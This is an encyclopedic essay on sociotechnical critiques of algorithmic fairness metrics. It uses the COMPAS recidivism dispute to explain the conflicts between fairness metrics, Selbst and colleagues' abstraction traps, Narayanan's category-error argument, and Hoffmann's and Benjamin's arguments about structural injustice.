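# Sociotechnical critiques of algorithmic fairness metrics

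## What fairness metrics measure, and why critics object

Fairness metrics are statistical tests that compare an algorithm's results or errors across groups of people. They come from fair machine learning, the research field that defines such tests and builds models to satisfy them. Researchers typically apply them to systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release from jail. A body of criticism of the metrics developed from 2019. The critics argue that fairness is a property of institutions and societies rather than of software. Their approach is usually called "sociotechnical" because it considers technology together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work.

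Both the metrics and the criticism owe much of their prominence to a dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool: a model that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. A company called Northpointe made it, and many US courts use it. In May 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters explained their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Through a public records request they got the scores of everyone whom Broward County, Florida, had put through the tool in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to criminal records. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, though traffic tickets did not. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low, and ProPublica lumped everything above that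 together as "higher risk". These were the counts:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica's headline finding comes from the first two rows. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, a false positive rate (the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged) of 45%. For white defendants, the rate was 23%. The opposite error was more common among white defendants. COMPAS had rated 48% of the white defendants who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

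Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis. According to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), Northpointe argued that ProPublica had picked the wrong test and that COMPAS satisfied a different one, predictive parity. This test requires that people labeled higher risk reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. COMPAS nearly met it by ProPublica's own figures, which show that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with that label reoffended.

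The main dispute was over which rates a fair tool has to equalise, but critics also challenged details of ProPublica's analysis. They thought it had set the threshold for "higher risk" too low, but the disparity remained at a higher threshold. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to get a false high-risk rating. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later identified a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their two-year samples, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution.

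### Three metrics

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning (2023), reduces them to three basic kinds. In the formulas below, A and B are two groups, and P(X | Y) is the share of people in Y who are also in X.

Demographic parity requires that each group receive the favourable decision at the same rate. For a risk assessment tool the favourable decision is not being flagged, so the condition amounts to equal flagging rates:

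P(flagged | A) = P(flagged | B)

COMPAS falls far short of demographic parity, because it rated 59% of the Black defendants in the table as higher risk and 35% of the white ones. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a group's selection rate below 80% of another's as a sign of possible discrimination, is a looser version of this metric. Demographic parity doesn't measure whether the decisions are correct. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The company satisfies demographic parity, but the carelessly chosen recruits then do worse on average, which gives their group a bad record. Chouldechova finds the metric hard to justify for predicting reoffending and sets it aside.

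Equal error rates, the standard behind ProPublica's charge, brings in what people in fact went on to do:

P(flagged | did not reoffend, A) = P(flagged | did not reoffend, B)

P(not flagged | reoffended, A) = P(not flagged | reoffended, B)

The top line equalises false positive rates across groups, and the bottom line equalises false negative rates, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Both reflect the idea that two people who behave alike should face the same risk of a mistake, whatever their group.

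Predictive parity swaps the two sides of the bar:

P(reoffended | flagged, A) = P(reoffended | flagged, B)

The starting point here is a judge who sees that a defendant has been flagged but doesn't know whether he will reoffend. If the flag meant a 75% chance of reoffending for one racial group and 40% for another, she would have a reason to interpret it differently depending on the defendant's race.

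People often confuse predictive parity with calibration, which requires that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group. Predictive parity instead compares groups' reoffending rates among everyone above a cut-off. If one group's flagged members tend to score further above the cut-off, they will reoffend more often, even though a given score means the same thing in every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) shows that even scores equal to the true probabilities can violate predictive parity once someone converts them into yes-or-no decisions.

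According to Barocas and colleagues, a model trained only to predict well tends to be roughly calibrated for each group, as long as it can detect group membership from the data. A developer who points to calibration has therefore shown something real about the scores, but not that anyone took special care over fairness.

Psychologists who studied educational and employment tests had worked out similar criteria half a century before 2016. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary asked whether the SAT, the US college admission test, predicted grades equally well for Black and white students. By 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass were discussing a criterion for hiring tests that is in effect predictive parity.

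### Why equal error rates and predictive parity conflict

In most cases, no tool can satisfy both ProPublica and Northpointe. An invented example shows why. Suppose that 500 people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 200 in another group of 1,000, so the groups' base rates are 50% and 20%. Suppose also that a tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and that 75% of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

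| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Predictive parity can hold exactly while people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher base rate of reoffending. If 75% of flags are correct in both groups, each group gets one wrong flag for every three correct ones. The group with more reoffenders gets more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and those wrong flags fall on fewer non-reoffenders.

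Adjusting the tool to equalize one measure makes another unequal. If it also flagged 20% of non-reoffenders in the lower-rate group, it would wrongly flag 160 people alongside the 120 reoffenders it catches. The error rates would then match, but only 43% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend, against 75% in the other group. Demographic parity creates a similar gap. If the tool flagged 400 people in each group, at least half of the flags in the lower-rate group would be wrong, because only 200 of its members reoffend.

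Chouldechova put the relation into one equation. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from the definitions of its terms and holds for any yes-or-no tool that flags at least some cases correctly. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ, unless PPV is 100%, in which case there are no wrong flags and both FPRs are zero.

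In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. For a tool with COMPAS's overall PPV and overall false negative rate in both groups, the equation gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so most of the gap would have appeared in any tool of that accuracy that met Northpointe's standard. This calculation cannot settle whether the gap is excusable, because it takes the base rates as given, and those measure new arrests rather than new crimes.

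Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of this result for scores rather than flags. They ask for calibration within each group and two kinds of balance, meaning that the average score for non-reoffenders is the same in both groups, and so is the average score for reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

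Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y that of reoffenders. Calibration requires a group's overall average score to equal its base rate, p, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, which rearranges to x = p·(1 − y + x). Balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. If the two groups have different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning that every non-reoffender scores zero and every reoffender scores one.

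Kleinberg and colleagues note that the proof applies equally when people assign the risk scores, so a court would still face the conflict if it stopped using the software. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the two exceptions exceedingly rare, which seems right for outcomes such as arrest or loan default.

The result's practical importance is less clear. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool which nearly satisfies all three conditions must be close to one of the exceptions. But in *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell and Bynum (2023) showed that many models can roughly equalise false positives, false negatives and predictive value at once, within a small margin of error, even when base rates differ moderately. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie identified which sets of common metrics a yes-or-no tool can satisfy together.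 The theorem therefore rules out meeting all three conditions exactly, outside those exceptions, but doesn't settle how large a deviation a court or a lender should accept.

### From the tool to the system around it

Choosing between the metrics requires a view of what a wrong flag does to a person, which the counts do not include. Chouldechova wrote in the same paper that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her calculations support this. She considers a policy that gives everyone above the cut-off a heavy penalty and everyone below it a light one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between two groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties a year apart, Black non-reoffenders would serve about two and a half months more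 on average than white non-reoffenders. Some agencies, however, use risk scores to decide who gets help. A high score is then closer to a benefit, and the same gap would favour the group flagged more often.

Barocas and colleagues also argue that the metrics don't show why a disparity exists. With two groups, a yes-or-no flag and a yes-or-no outcome, every metric described here can be calculated from eight counts, such as those in the COMPAS table. Those counts could be the same whether a difference in flagging rates came from a spiteful official or from inequality that took shape long before anyone reached the courthouse.

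A sociotechnical system is the larger system that a tool is part of. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, describe its three building blocks as technologies, people, and institutions (the formal and informal rules that govern how people deal with one another). In their example of an algorithm that looks for welfare fraud, the system also includes the civil servants who may or may not have room to overrule the algorithm, an agency that may care more about catching fraud than about avoiding false accusations, and whatever right of appeal the accused has.

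*People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)* (2026) traces the sociotechnical idea to a 1951 study of British coal mining by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London. *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (Chen and Metcalf, 2024) describes the case. New machinery should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled out the gains. Miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of their own coal, and the machines needed large crews whose output nobody could trace to a team. The researchers concluded that the machinery and the miners' social order had to be understood as one unit. Science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies and technologies shape each other, later adopted the word "sociotechnical" and broadened its meaning. Wiebe Bijker, for example, studied why some early bicycle designs survived and others disappeared,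 and found that ideas about how women should travel were a large part of the reason. The Tavistock researchers had wanted to make a workplace run better and had largely left power relations in the background. Critics of fairness metrics draw mainly on the later work in science and technology studies.

Critics make two objections, which are easy to confuse. The first is that the metrics are applied to the wrong object. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as criminal justice, and not of a model inside it. The second is that the metrics reflect too narrow an idea of justice, one that compares groups' results but ignores the conditions that produced them. Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Ruha Benjamin are among the best-known proponents of this view. A person could accept either objection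 without the other. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. A critic making the first objection would want to know how Broward County's judges used the scores. Even if the judges had followed the scores exactly, a critic making the second could ask why the state was jailing people for crimes they might commit.

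## The argument that fairness belongs to whole systems, not to models

Selbst, boyd and colleagues were criticising their own field. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped in 2015 to turn the four-fifths rule into a formal metric, and the 2019 paper includes that work among its examples of what goes wrong. Selbst and colleagues call most individual contributions to fair machine learning "excellent on their own terms", but they object to a habit that nearly all of this research shares. Computer scientists learn abstraction in their first course: they describe a system by its inputs and outputs and leave out its internals and surroundings. Fair machine learning researchers extended the habit to fairness, treating it as another property of a model that an engineer can specify and optimise. The paper describes five mistakes, which it calls traps, that follow from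 leaving out the court or workplace around the model.

### The framing trap

A developer falls into the framing trap by failing to model the whole system that ought to be fair. This usually happens early, when the developer chooses which records to learn from and which outcome to predict, often based on what data is available, and then takes those choices as given. Researchers in fair machine learning had already widened this frame a little by asking whether the data or the chosen outcome puts a group at a disadvantage. Selbst and colleagues want the frame to include the people who act on the predictions as well.

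Their example is the pretrial hearing, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant, set bail or detain him. The tool produces a score, but the judge's decision is what matters to the defendant. A tool might come with a guarantee that racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage if the court uses certain thresholds. That guarantee holds only if judges follow the scores. Some judges defer to them, others ignore them, and others depart from them in biased ways.

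A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Two groups each contain 1,000 harmless defendants, meaning people who would neither miss court nor be arrested again, and judges release everyone the tool doesn't flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Flagged, but the judge releases them | 100 | 50 |
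| Wrongly detained | 100 | 150 |
| Rate of wrongful detention | 10% | 15% |

The tool's false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so an auditor who examined only the tool would find no disparity on that measure. But harmless people in group B are 1.5 times as likely to be jailed as those in group A. If the judges kept these habits, equalising wrongful detention would require a tool that wrongly flagged about 133 people in group B and 200 in group A, which would fail the test of equal error rates.

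*Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants when Kentucky introduced risk assessment into bail decisions. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, Stevenson writes that the tool was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Within any one county, releases rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants.

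Equal treatment within each county can produce a gap across the state. In another invented example, a rural county has 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. The release rate rises by ten percentage points for everyone in the rural county and by two points for everyone in the urban one. Across both counties, it rises by about seven points for white defendants and about three for Black defendants, because most of the white defendants live where the judges changed most.

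The Kentucky case supports the framing argument well, since nobody could have found this gap by testing the scores. But Stevenson found it by comparing groups, and her comparison resembles demographic parity applied to judges' decisions instead of a tool's flags. The framing trap is therefore a reason to continue measuring into later stages of the process.

*Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely there, as it did in Kentucky, although reformers had held up Virginia's instrument as a national model. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who used both states as case studies, wrote that the effects of such tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

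### Portability and formalism

The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool built for one social setting into another, where it may mislead or do harm. It arises because programmers rightly value code that other people can reuse. Machine learning practitioners sort problems by task. Predicting reoffending, loan default and poor performance at work all count as classification, so the same software can serve a court, a bank and an employer. Fairness researchers have worked the same way. Selbst and colleagues point to one well-regarded paper that describes a "fair wrapper", a procedure that developers can add to any classifier to make its results fair.

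Any such procedure rests on assumptions about the world. Friedler had described two possible assumptions in earlier work: that the recorded data closely match the facts that matter, and that the groups are basically alike with respect to the task. The first is doubtful for arrest records if police patrol some districts more heavily than others. A designer who takes this seriously and builds a particular court's habits into the model ends up with a tool that may fit only that court. Statistical methods can adapt a model to new data, but they treat a change of setting as a shift in the data's distribution, which the authors think leaves out most of what differs between two courts.

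They take an example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because its designers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

The formalism trap is the expectation that a mathematical formula can capture the full meaning of a social concept such as fairness. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" identifies two difficulties with this. One is that mathematics cannot choose between conflicting metrics, because the consequences of a mistake vary with the setting. When an employer's software screens CVs, a wrongly rejected applicant has no further chance, whereas a wrongly accepted one gets an unnecessary interview. In a criminal court, by contrast, a false positive keeps a person locked up.

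The other difficulty is that perhaps none of the formulas describes fairness adequately. Selbst and colleagues give three reasons:

- Fairness is procedural. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same worker for another reason. The outcome is identical, so a metric that looks only at outcomes cannot separate the two cases.
- It is contextual. People draw distinctions all the time, and the philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that only the cultural context can determine which of them are wrongful.
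- It is contestable. Courts, legislatures and social movements keep revising what counts as discrimination, and a developer who writes one definition into software has taken a side without any public process.

The four-fifths rule illustrates the procedural point. An employer who falls below 80% does not automatically break the law. The employer can respond that the test is job-related and necessary to the business, and the person suing can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. A metric that only checks the 80% threshold captures just the first step of this process. Still, a crude number can be useful within a legal procedure, as long as nobody treats it as the final decision.

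### Ripple effects and solutionism

Judges may change their behaviour once a risk assessment tool arrives, even if its developer modelled them carefully. Selbst and colleagues use the term "ripple effect trap" for the failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system around it. Before risk assessment, a judge heard a probation officer's recommendation and formed her own view of the defendant. Now she sees a calculated score first. She may defer to it because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion on her work, and her response may change after she has seen thousands of scores.

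The values of the court can shift too. Criminal lawyers recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A sentencing tool scores only one consideration, the risk that the offender will commit another crime, which may come to outweigh the others. Defendants can also adapt. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and it is easy to guess which answer is safer. If enough people lie, a model that relies on honest answers will make inaccurate predictions.

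More recent interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, reported in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), suggest that judges also use scores for their own purposes. In pretrial hearings, they invoked scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, which helped them cope with heavy caseloads, public scrutiny, and the competing duties to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions. The interviews cannot establish how many defendants were worse off as a result, but they make it hard to assume that judges respond to scores in a fixed way.

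The solutionism trap is the failure to recognise that the best solution may not involve technology. Fair machine learning is prone to it because its researchers start with a model and work outwards, so they never ask whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues think building a model is likely to be a mistake when people are still fighting over what fairness requires, or when the setting is too complex to model with the information available. Both may be true of pretrial detention. Missing a court date may in practice be a sign of poverty, in which case a tool that predicts it accurately will pick out poor people. Selbst and colleagues would have a designer compare any proposed tool with the existing human process and with policies that make prediction unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for everyone charged with a non-violent crime.

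### The remedies, and how much a model can include

Most of the remedies in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" come from science and technology studies. The paper recommends avoiding the framing trap through what the sociologist John Law called "heterogeneous engineering", designing the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone is useless without masts, chargers, phone companies and regulators, and a company that designed one without considering these would be making the same mistake as a developer who ignores the judges who will use a model. The paper also recommends that developers avoid the portability trap by recording what their code is for and where it shouldn't be used. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use "scripts".

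On formalism, Selbst and colleagues advise asking whose definition of fairness is being adopted. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker had observed that a new technology means different things to different groups until one interpretation prevails, often because powerful companies back it rather than because it works best. A problem can also appear solved because someone has redefined it to suit the solution. Selbst and colleagues fear that this is happening to fairness, with researchers and vendors settling on definitions a computer can handle while the people the tools score have little say. They suggest working with advocacy groups and affected communities, and giving defence lawyers a formal way to challenge a score.

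They also advise designers to go through the traps in reverse. The designer first asks whether the situation calls for a technical tool at all, then how the tool would change the people around it, perhaps by running a pilot. The designer then considers the definition of fairness, the fit with the local setting and the boundary of the model, in that order. The reversal matters because a designer who starts with the boundary has already assumed that there will be a model. Sometimes the law has already settled whether to use a tool, as in Pennsylvania, which requires a risk assessment tool for sentencing, and the designer moves on to the remaining checks.

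An engineer might object that no model can include everything. Judges answer to voters, voters read newspapers, and a model that included every such connection would never be finished. "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" agrees that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and that including the whole network would destroy the benefits of abstraction. It asks for a boundary that includes at least one social element alongside the technical ones, and a plain statement of what lies inside it, so that users know how far any guarantee of fairness reaches. Researchers who work far from any application can at least state the limits of their results.

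That is a reasonable answer, but it leaves the designer to work out which social element matters. In the two invented counties above, a designer who added an average judge to the model would predict that releases rise by six points for everyone. The model would include a social element but still miss the racial gap, which came from differences between judges. A pilot in several counties might have revealed the gap, so the remedy works best where someone can observe the tool in use before the court commits to it.

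### Fairness as a category error

Selbst and colleagues mention that calling a tool fair apart from its social context is a category error, but they prefer the term "abstraction error", and their remedies amount to better abstraction. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, keeps the stronger term, "category error". In his view, an algorithm's statistical properties are only weakly connected to what happens to people, and debates over which metric it should satisfy mostly miss the point.

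Even if COMPAS had no racial disparity, as Narayanan imagines, it would still face other objections. Detaining people based on a prediction arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants might be unable to understand or challenge their scores. Communities that already have many members incarcerated would bear more of the indirect harms, and the tool might delay deeper reform by making a bad system tolerable. Narayanan argues that comparisons between groups have drawn attention away from these objections, though he doesn't insist that the objections succeed.

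The example is persuasive about the limits of metrics, but "category error" seems too strong. If a tool wrongly flags 200 harmless defendants in one group and 100 in another, and judges release half of them regardless of group, the tool's errors will still put 100 people from the first group and 50 from the second in jail. Calling that tool unfair is both meaningful and relevant. Narayanan's working position is milder than his title. He stands by the view in his textbook with Barocas and Hardt that unequal error rates are a meaningful warning sign about the wider system, and that no metric should serve as a constraint for engineers to satisfy.

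Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", a term he takes from earlier work, instead of fair algorithms. He uses "bureaucracy" for any public or private organisation in which senior people set policy and front-line staff apply it. An algorithmic bureaucracy uses software for some of this work. He looks at three kinds of decision in these organisations.

The organisation has to decide what it values. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators cannot rank their values in advance and that they discover them only by choosing between concrete policies. But a predictive model needs an objective at the start, and the person who supplies it may be an engineer who picks whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks something similar has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have favoured maximising total benefit over other moral considerations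 without much public debate.

Then it has to turn those values into a policy, for instance by choosing the level of risk at which a court should detain someone. In 2022, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, and that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. They concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Narayanan acknowledges that surveys of hypothetical choices are open to dispute. But if the finding is even roughly right, it applies to every detained defendant, and comparing groups would not have revealed it.

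Last, someone has to apply the policy to individual cases. Narayanan argues that front-line discretion is often valuable because no policy covers every situation. Judges who override a risk score often do so for moral reasons that the tool's designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study he cites, 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information it lacked. The other 90% did not, and discretion also produced the gap in Kentucky. He calls for research on how to help more judges override well, which depends on training, explanations and screen design as much as on models.

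Narayanan's chapter appears in a 2026 collection, *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, paired with "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" by Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. According to the editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Mitchell argues that making algorithms fair is morally important but impossible in principle to achieve completely, since no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Shea's (2026) review of the collection quotes her as writing that fairness "can only be manifested within contexts" and in relation to something in particular. The two chapters disagree less than the series' promise of opposing views suggests, since both reject the idea of a fair algorithm in the abstract. But Mitchell keeps fairness as a goal for the people who build algorithms, while Narayanan would have them and everyone else look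 first at the organisation.

### General-purpose language models

If fairness depends on context, it is hard to establish for a system built for every context. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) argues that no general-purpose language model can be fair across all its uses. A developer can test a risk assessment tool on the population of one county, but a chatbot has no such target population. Its uses also have conflicting requirements. A lender may want a model to disregard gender, but removing that information would make the model worse for a doctor who needs it to consider sex or pregnancy. Anthis and colleagues do not develop this argument mathematically, and they allow that new technical frameworks might overcome it. They also suggest that models may eventually follow a general instruction to apply the right standard in each setting. For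 now, they recommend testing models in specific uses and ask companies to share data on how people use them. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models playing economic games often behaved differently when the researchers reworded a game without changing the payoffs. The changes were largest in games that prompt thoughts of fairness or cooperation, and small in a purely numerical choice between lotteries. These experiments did not compare demographic groups, but they suggest that even within a single use, a model that passes a fairness test under one wording may fail it under another.

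## The argument that fairness metrics leave structural injustice in place

People who apply fairness metrics compare how groups fare inside an institution, such as a court or a bank, and take the institution itself as given. Critics such as Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Ruha Benjamin argue that the institution is often the problem. They focus on structural injustice, which is disadvantage that institutions and norms produce together, even without a single wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave what *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) calls the classic definition. On her account, structural injustice exists when social processes expose large categories of people to domination, or threaten to deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities.

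US housing is a standard example. From the 1930s, official maps marked many Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages, a practice called redlining. *Evidence Without Injustice* cites research tying redlining to lower home ownership and property values. A lender who now predicts default partly from family wealth may apply the same accurate rule to everyone and still reject a larger share of applicants whose grandparents were shut out by redlining.

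### Three limits that fairness research shares with US law

Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, argues that fairness research echoes US antidiscrimination law and risks inheriting weaknesses that legal scholars had described decades earlier. One is the search for a bad actor. In 1978 Alan Freeman showed how the Supreme Court had narrowed fault and causation. A victim of discrimination had to find a blameworthy individual and trace a mechanical link from that person's conduct to a particular harm, even if other conditions would have produced the same harm. This made discrimination look like the misconduct of a few people.

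Hoffmann thinks fairness researchers have mostly shifted blame from bad actors to bad data or bad algorithms. When a system gives unfair results, they look for a skewed training set or blind spots in the engineering team, and describe bias as something that "sneaks in". Her example is unconscious bias training at technology firms. Research on unconscious bias showed how widespread it is, which could have discouraged the search for culprits. Instead, she writes, people treat bias as an intruder and consider their "demons exorcized" after a few seminars.

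The racial gap after Kentucky's bail reform fits her argument because it came from differences between counties, so a search for a biased judge might have found nobody responsible. But Freeman's complaint applies less well to the part of US law that lets workers challenge a hiring practice for its effects, without proof of intent. That part includes the four-fifths rule and the metrics derived from it.

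The next limit Hoffmann identifies is single-axis thinking, which treats race and gender as separate questions. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989, studied lawsuits that Black women brought against their employers. The women lost partly because courts compared them with Black men when they alleged race discrimination and with white women when they alleged sex discrimination. An employer who treated both groups well could defeat both claims.

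An auditor who checks race and gender separately can make the same mistake. In this invented example, a risk assessment tool has a false positive rate of exactly 20% for Black people, white people, women and men:

| | Harmless people | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black men | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| White women | 400 | 70 | 17.5% |
| White men | 400 | 90 | 22.5% |

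In 2017, Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed certifying fairness across a vast number of subgroups at once. Hoffmann calls their method an improvement but says it is not yet intersectional. The method combines categories the auditor already has, whereas Crenshaw wanted to know how institutions create categories and rank the people in them. In the cases she studied, the way courts sorted claims had made Black women vulnerable, and no list of subgroups would reveal that.

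Hoffmann thinks Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru came closer in their 2018 study of facial recognition, because they showed that a system's labels for race and gender can interact to produce new distinctions. But their stated aim of more representative face datasets did not address how institutions use facial recognition, a problem both researchers have raised elsewhere.

Single-axis thinking also tends to focus on disadvantage rather than advantage. A gap between two groups reflects one group's advantage as much as the other's disadvantage, so this criticism applies more to how researchers use metrics than to the metrics themselves. For example, an employer might equalise pass rates for a hiring test that penalises career breaks, without asking why an unbroken career should count as merit.

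Equal error rates can also hide unequal power. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro (2016) treated roughly equal rates of false positives and false negatives as non-discrimination. Hoffmann replies that a better-off person is more likely to have the time and money to contest a mistake. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 100 people in each of two equally large groups. If 60 people in the richer group and 20 in the poorer one get the decision reversed, 40 and 80 remain wrongly rejected, even though the tool's error rates are equal. An auditor could find this gap by counting again after appeals, but the people who couldn't afford to appeal would still need help.

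The last limit Hoffmann identifies is a focus on only a few goods that can be distributed, namely rights, opportunities and resources. Hoffmann bases this point more on political philosophy than on case law. Young and other critics of distributive theories of justice argued that these theories neglect the institutions that determine what people can do with their share. For example, a building without wheelchair access excludes capable wheelchair users no matter how fairly its owner hands out jobs.

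Research on data and discrimination clusters around hiring, credit, policing and similar areas. To show a harm outside them, Hoffmann cites Safiya Noble's account of the explicit and degrading results Google returned for the search "black girls". The search was not deciding who got a loan or a job, so there was no error rate to equalise. Hoffmann also doubts that an apology or a payment can repair an attack on someone's dignity.

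Hoffmann discusses only US ideas of fairness, so the parallels may be weaker in countries whose discrimination law developed differently. She also says she is not offering a "fatal diagnosis", and accepts that rights, opportunities and resources may belong in any solution. Her article therefore better supports doing more than audits than abandoning them.

### Benjamin's New Jim Code

Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, made a related argument for a wider readership in her 2019 book *Race After Technology*. Her phrase "the New Jim Code" combines computer code with Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. It also borrows from the legal scholar Michelle Alexander, who called mass incarceration "the new Jim Crow". Hopkins explains in a review of the book that the term refers to technologies that reproduce existing inequities but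 are promoted as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of the past. Their reputation for objectivity makes the results harder to challenge, and certifying them as fair could add to that reputation.

Benjamin describes four forms:

- Engineered inequity means designs that actively work to amplify a hierarchy. Among her cases are social credit systems, which she treats as a form of automated control over people.
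- Default discrimination results when designers ignore social divisions and so reproduce them. In 2013 a Black Twitter user reported that Google Maps had told her to turn onto "Malcolm Ten Boulevard", reading the X in Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. She concluded that no Black engineers worked there. Benjamin treats such glitches as signs of a lasting pattern.
- Coded exposure concerns who is visible and on what terms. The film industry calibrated colour film on white subjects, so it distorted dark skin, while surveillance cameras disproportionately watch dark-skinned people.
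- Technological benevolence covers supposed fixes that do harm. Electronic monitoring lets people out of jail, but it extends surveillance into the rest of their lives.

The last form, which Benjamin includes in *The New Jim Code* in a lecture abstract, is the most awkward for fairness researchers because it covers designs that aim to fix racial bias but do the opposite. For instance, a researcher could equalise the rates at which a court wrongly assigns ankle monitors to Black and white defendants, and so make it easier for the court to monitor more defendants of both races.

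Benjamin's alternative is what she calls abolitionist tools, named after the movements to abolish slavery and prisons. They include efforts to get people out of jail, and alliances and archives that help working-class people of colour understand and contest technology. She is wary of treating liberation as a design problem. According to Hopkins, she suggests that people might demand "just plain old liberation" instead of "liberatory designs". On that view, raising bail money for a defendant could do more than improving the algorithm that decides who wears a monitor.

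Reviewers have mostly been sympathetic, but *Discriminatory data*, a review in *Radical Philosophy*, criticises the book for leaving unclear how far technology "can or does codify beauty". It also notes that the Malcolm X error could be random. More broadly, Benjamin deliberately questions the usual distinction between evidence and anecdote. Her cases make a mechanism easy to recognise, but they cannot establish how common it is, or whether a more diverse team would have prevented a particular error.

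### Power, and a system that should not exist

Pratyusha Kalluri urges readers of her *Nature* article, *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair* (2020), to ask instead how it shifts power. Ben Green's experience illustrates the difference. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism* (2026), he recalls working on an algorithm to help prevent gun violence while police departments across the United States were using similar systems to arrest people at risk rather than support them. Two cities could use the same list of names, with the same error rates for every group, yet one could send social workers and the other police officers.

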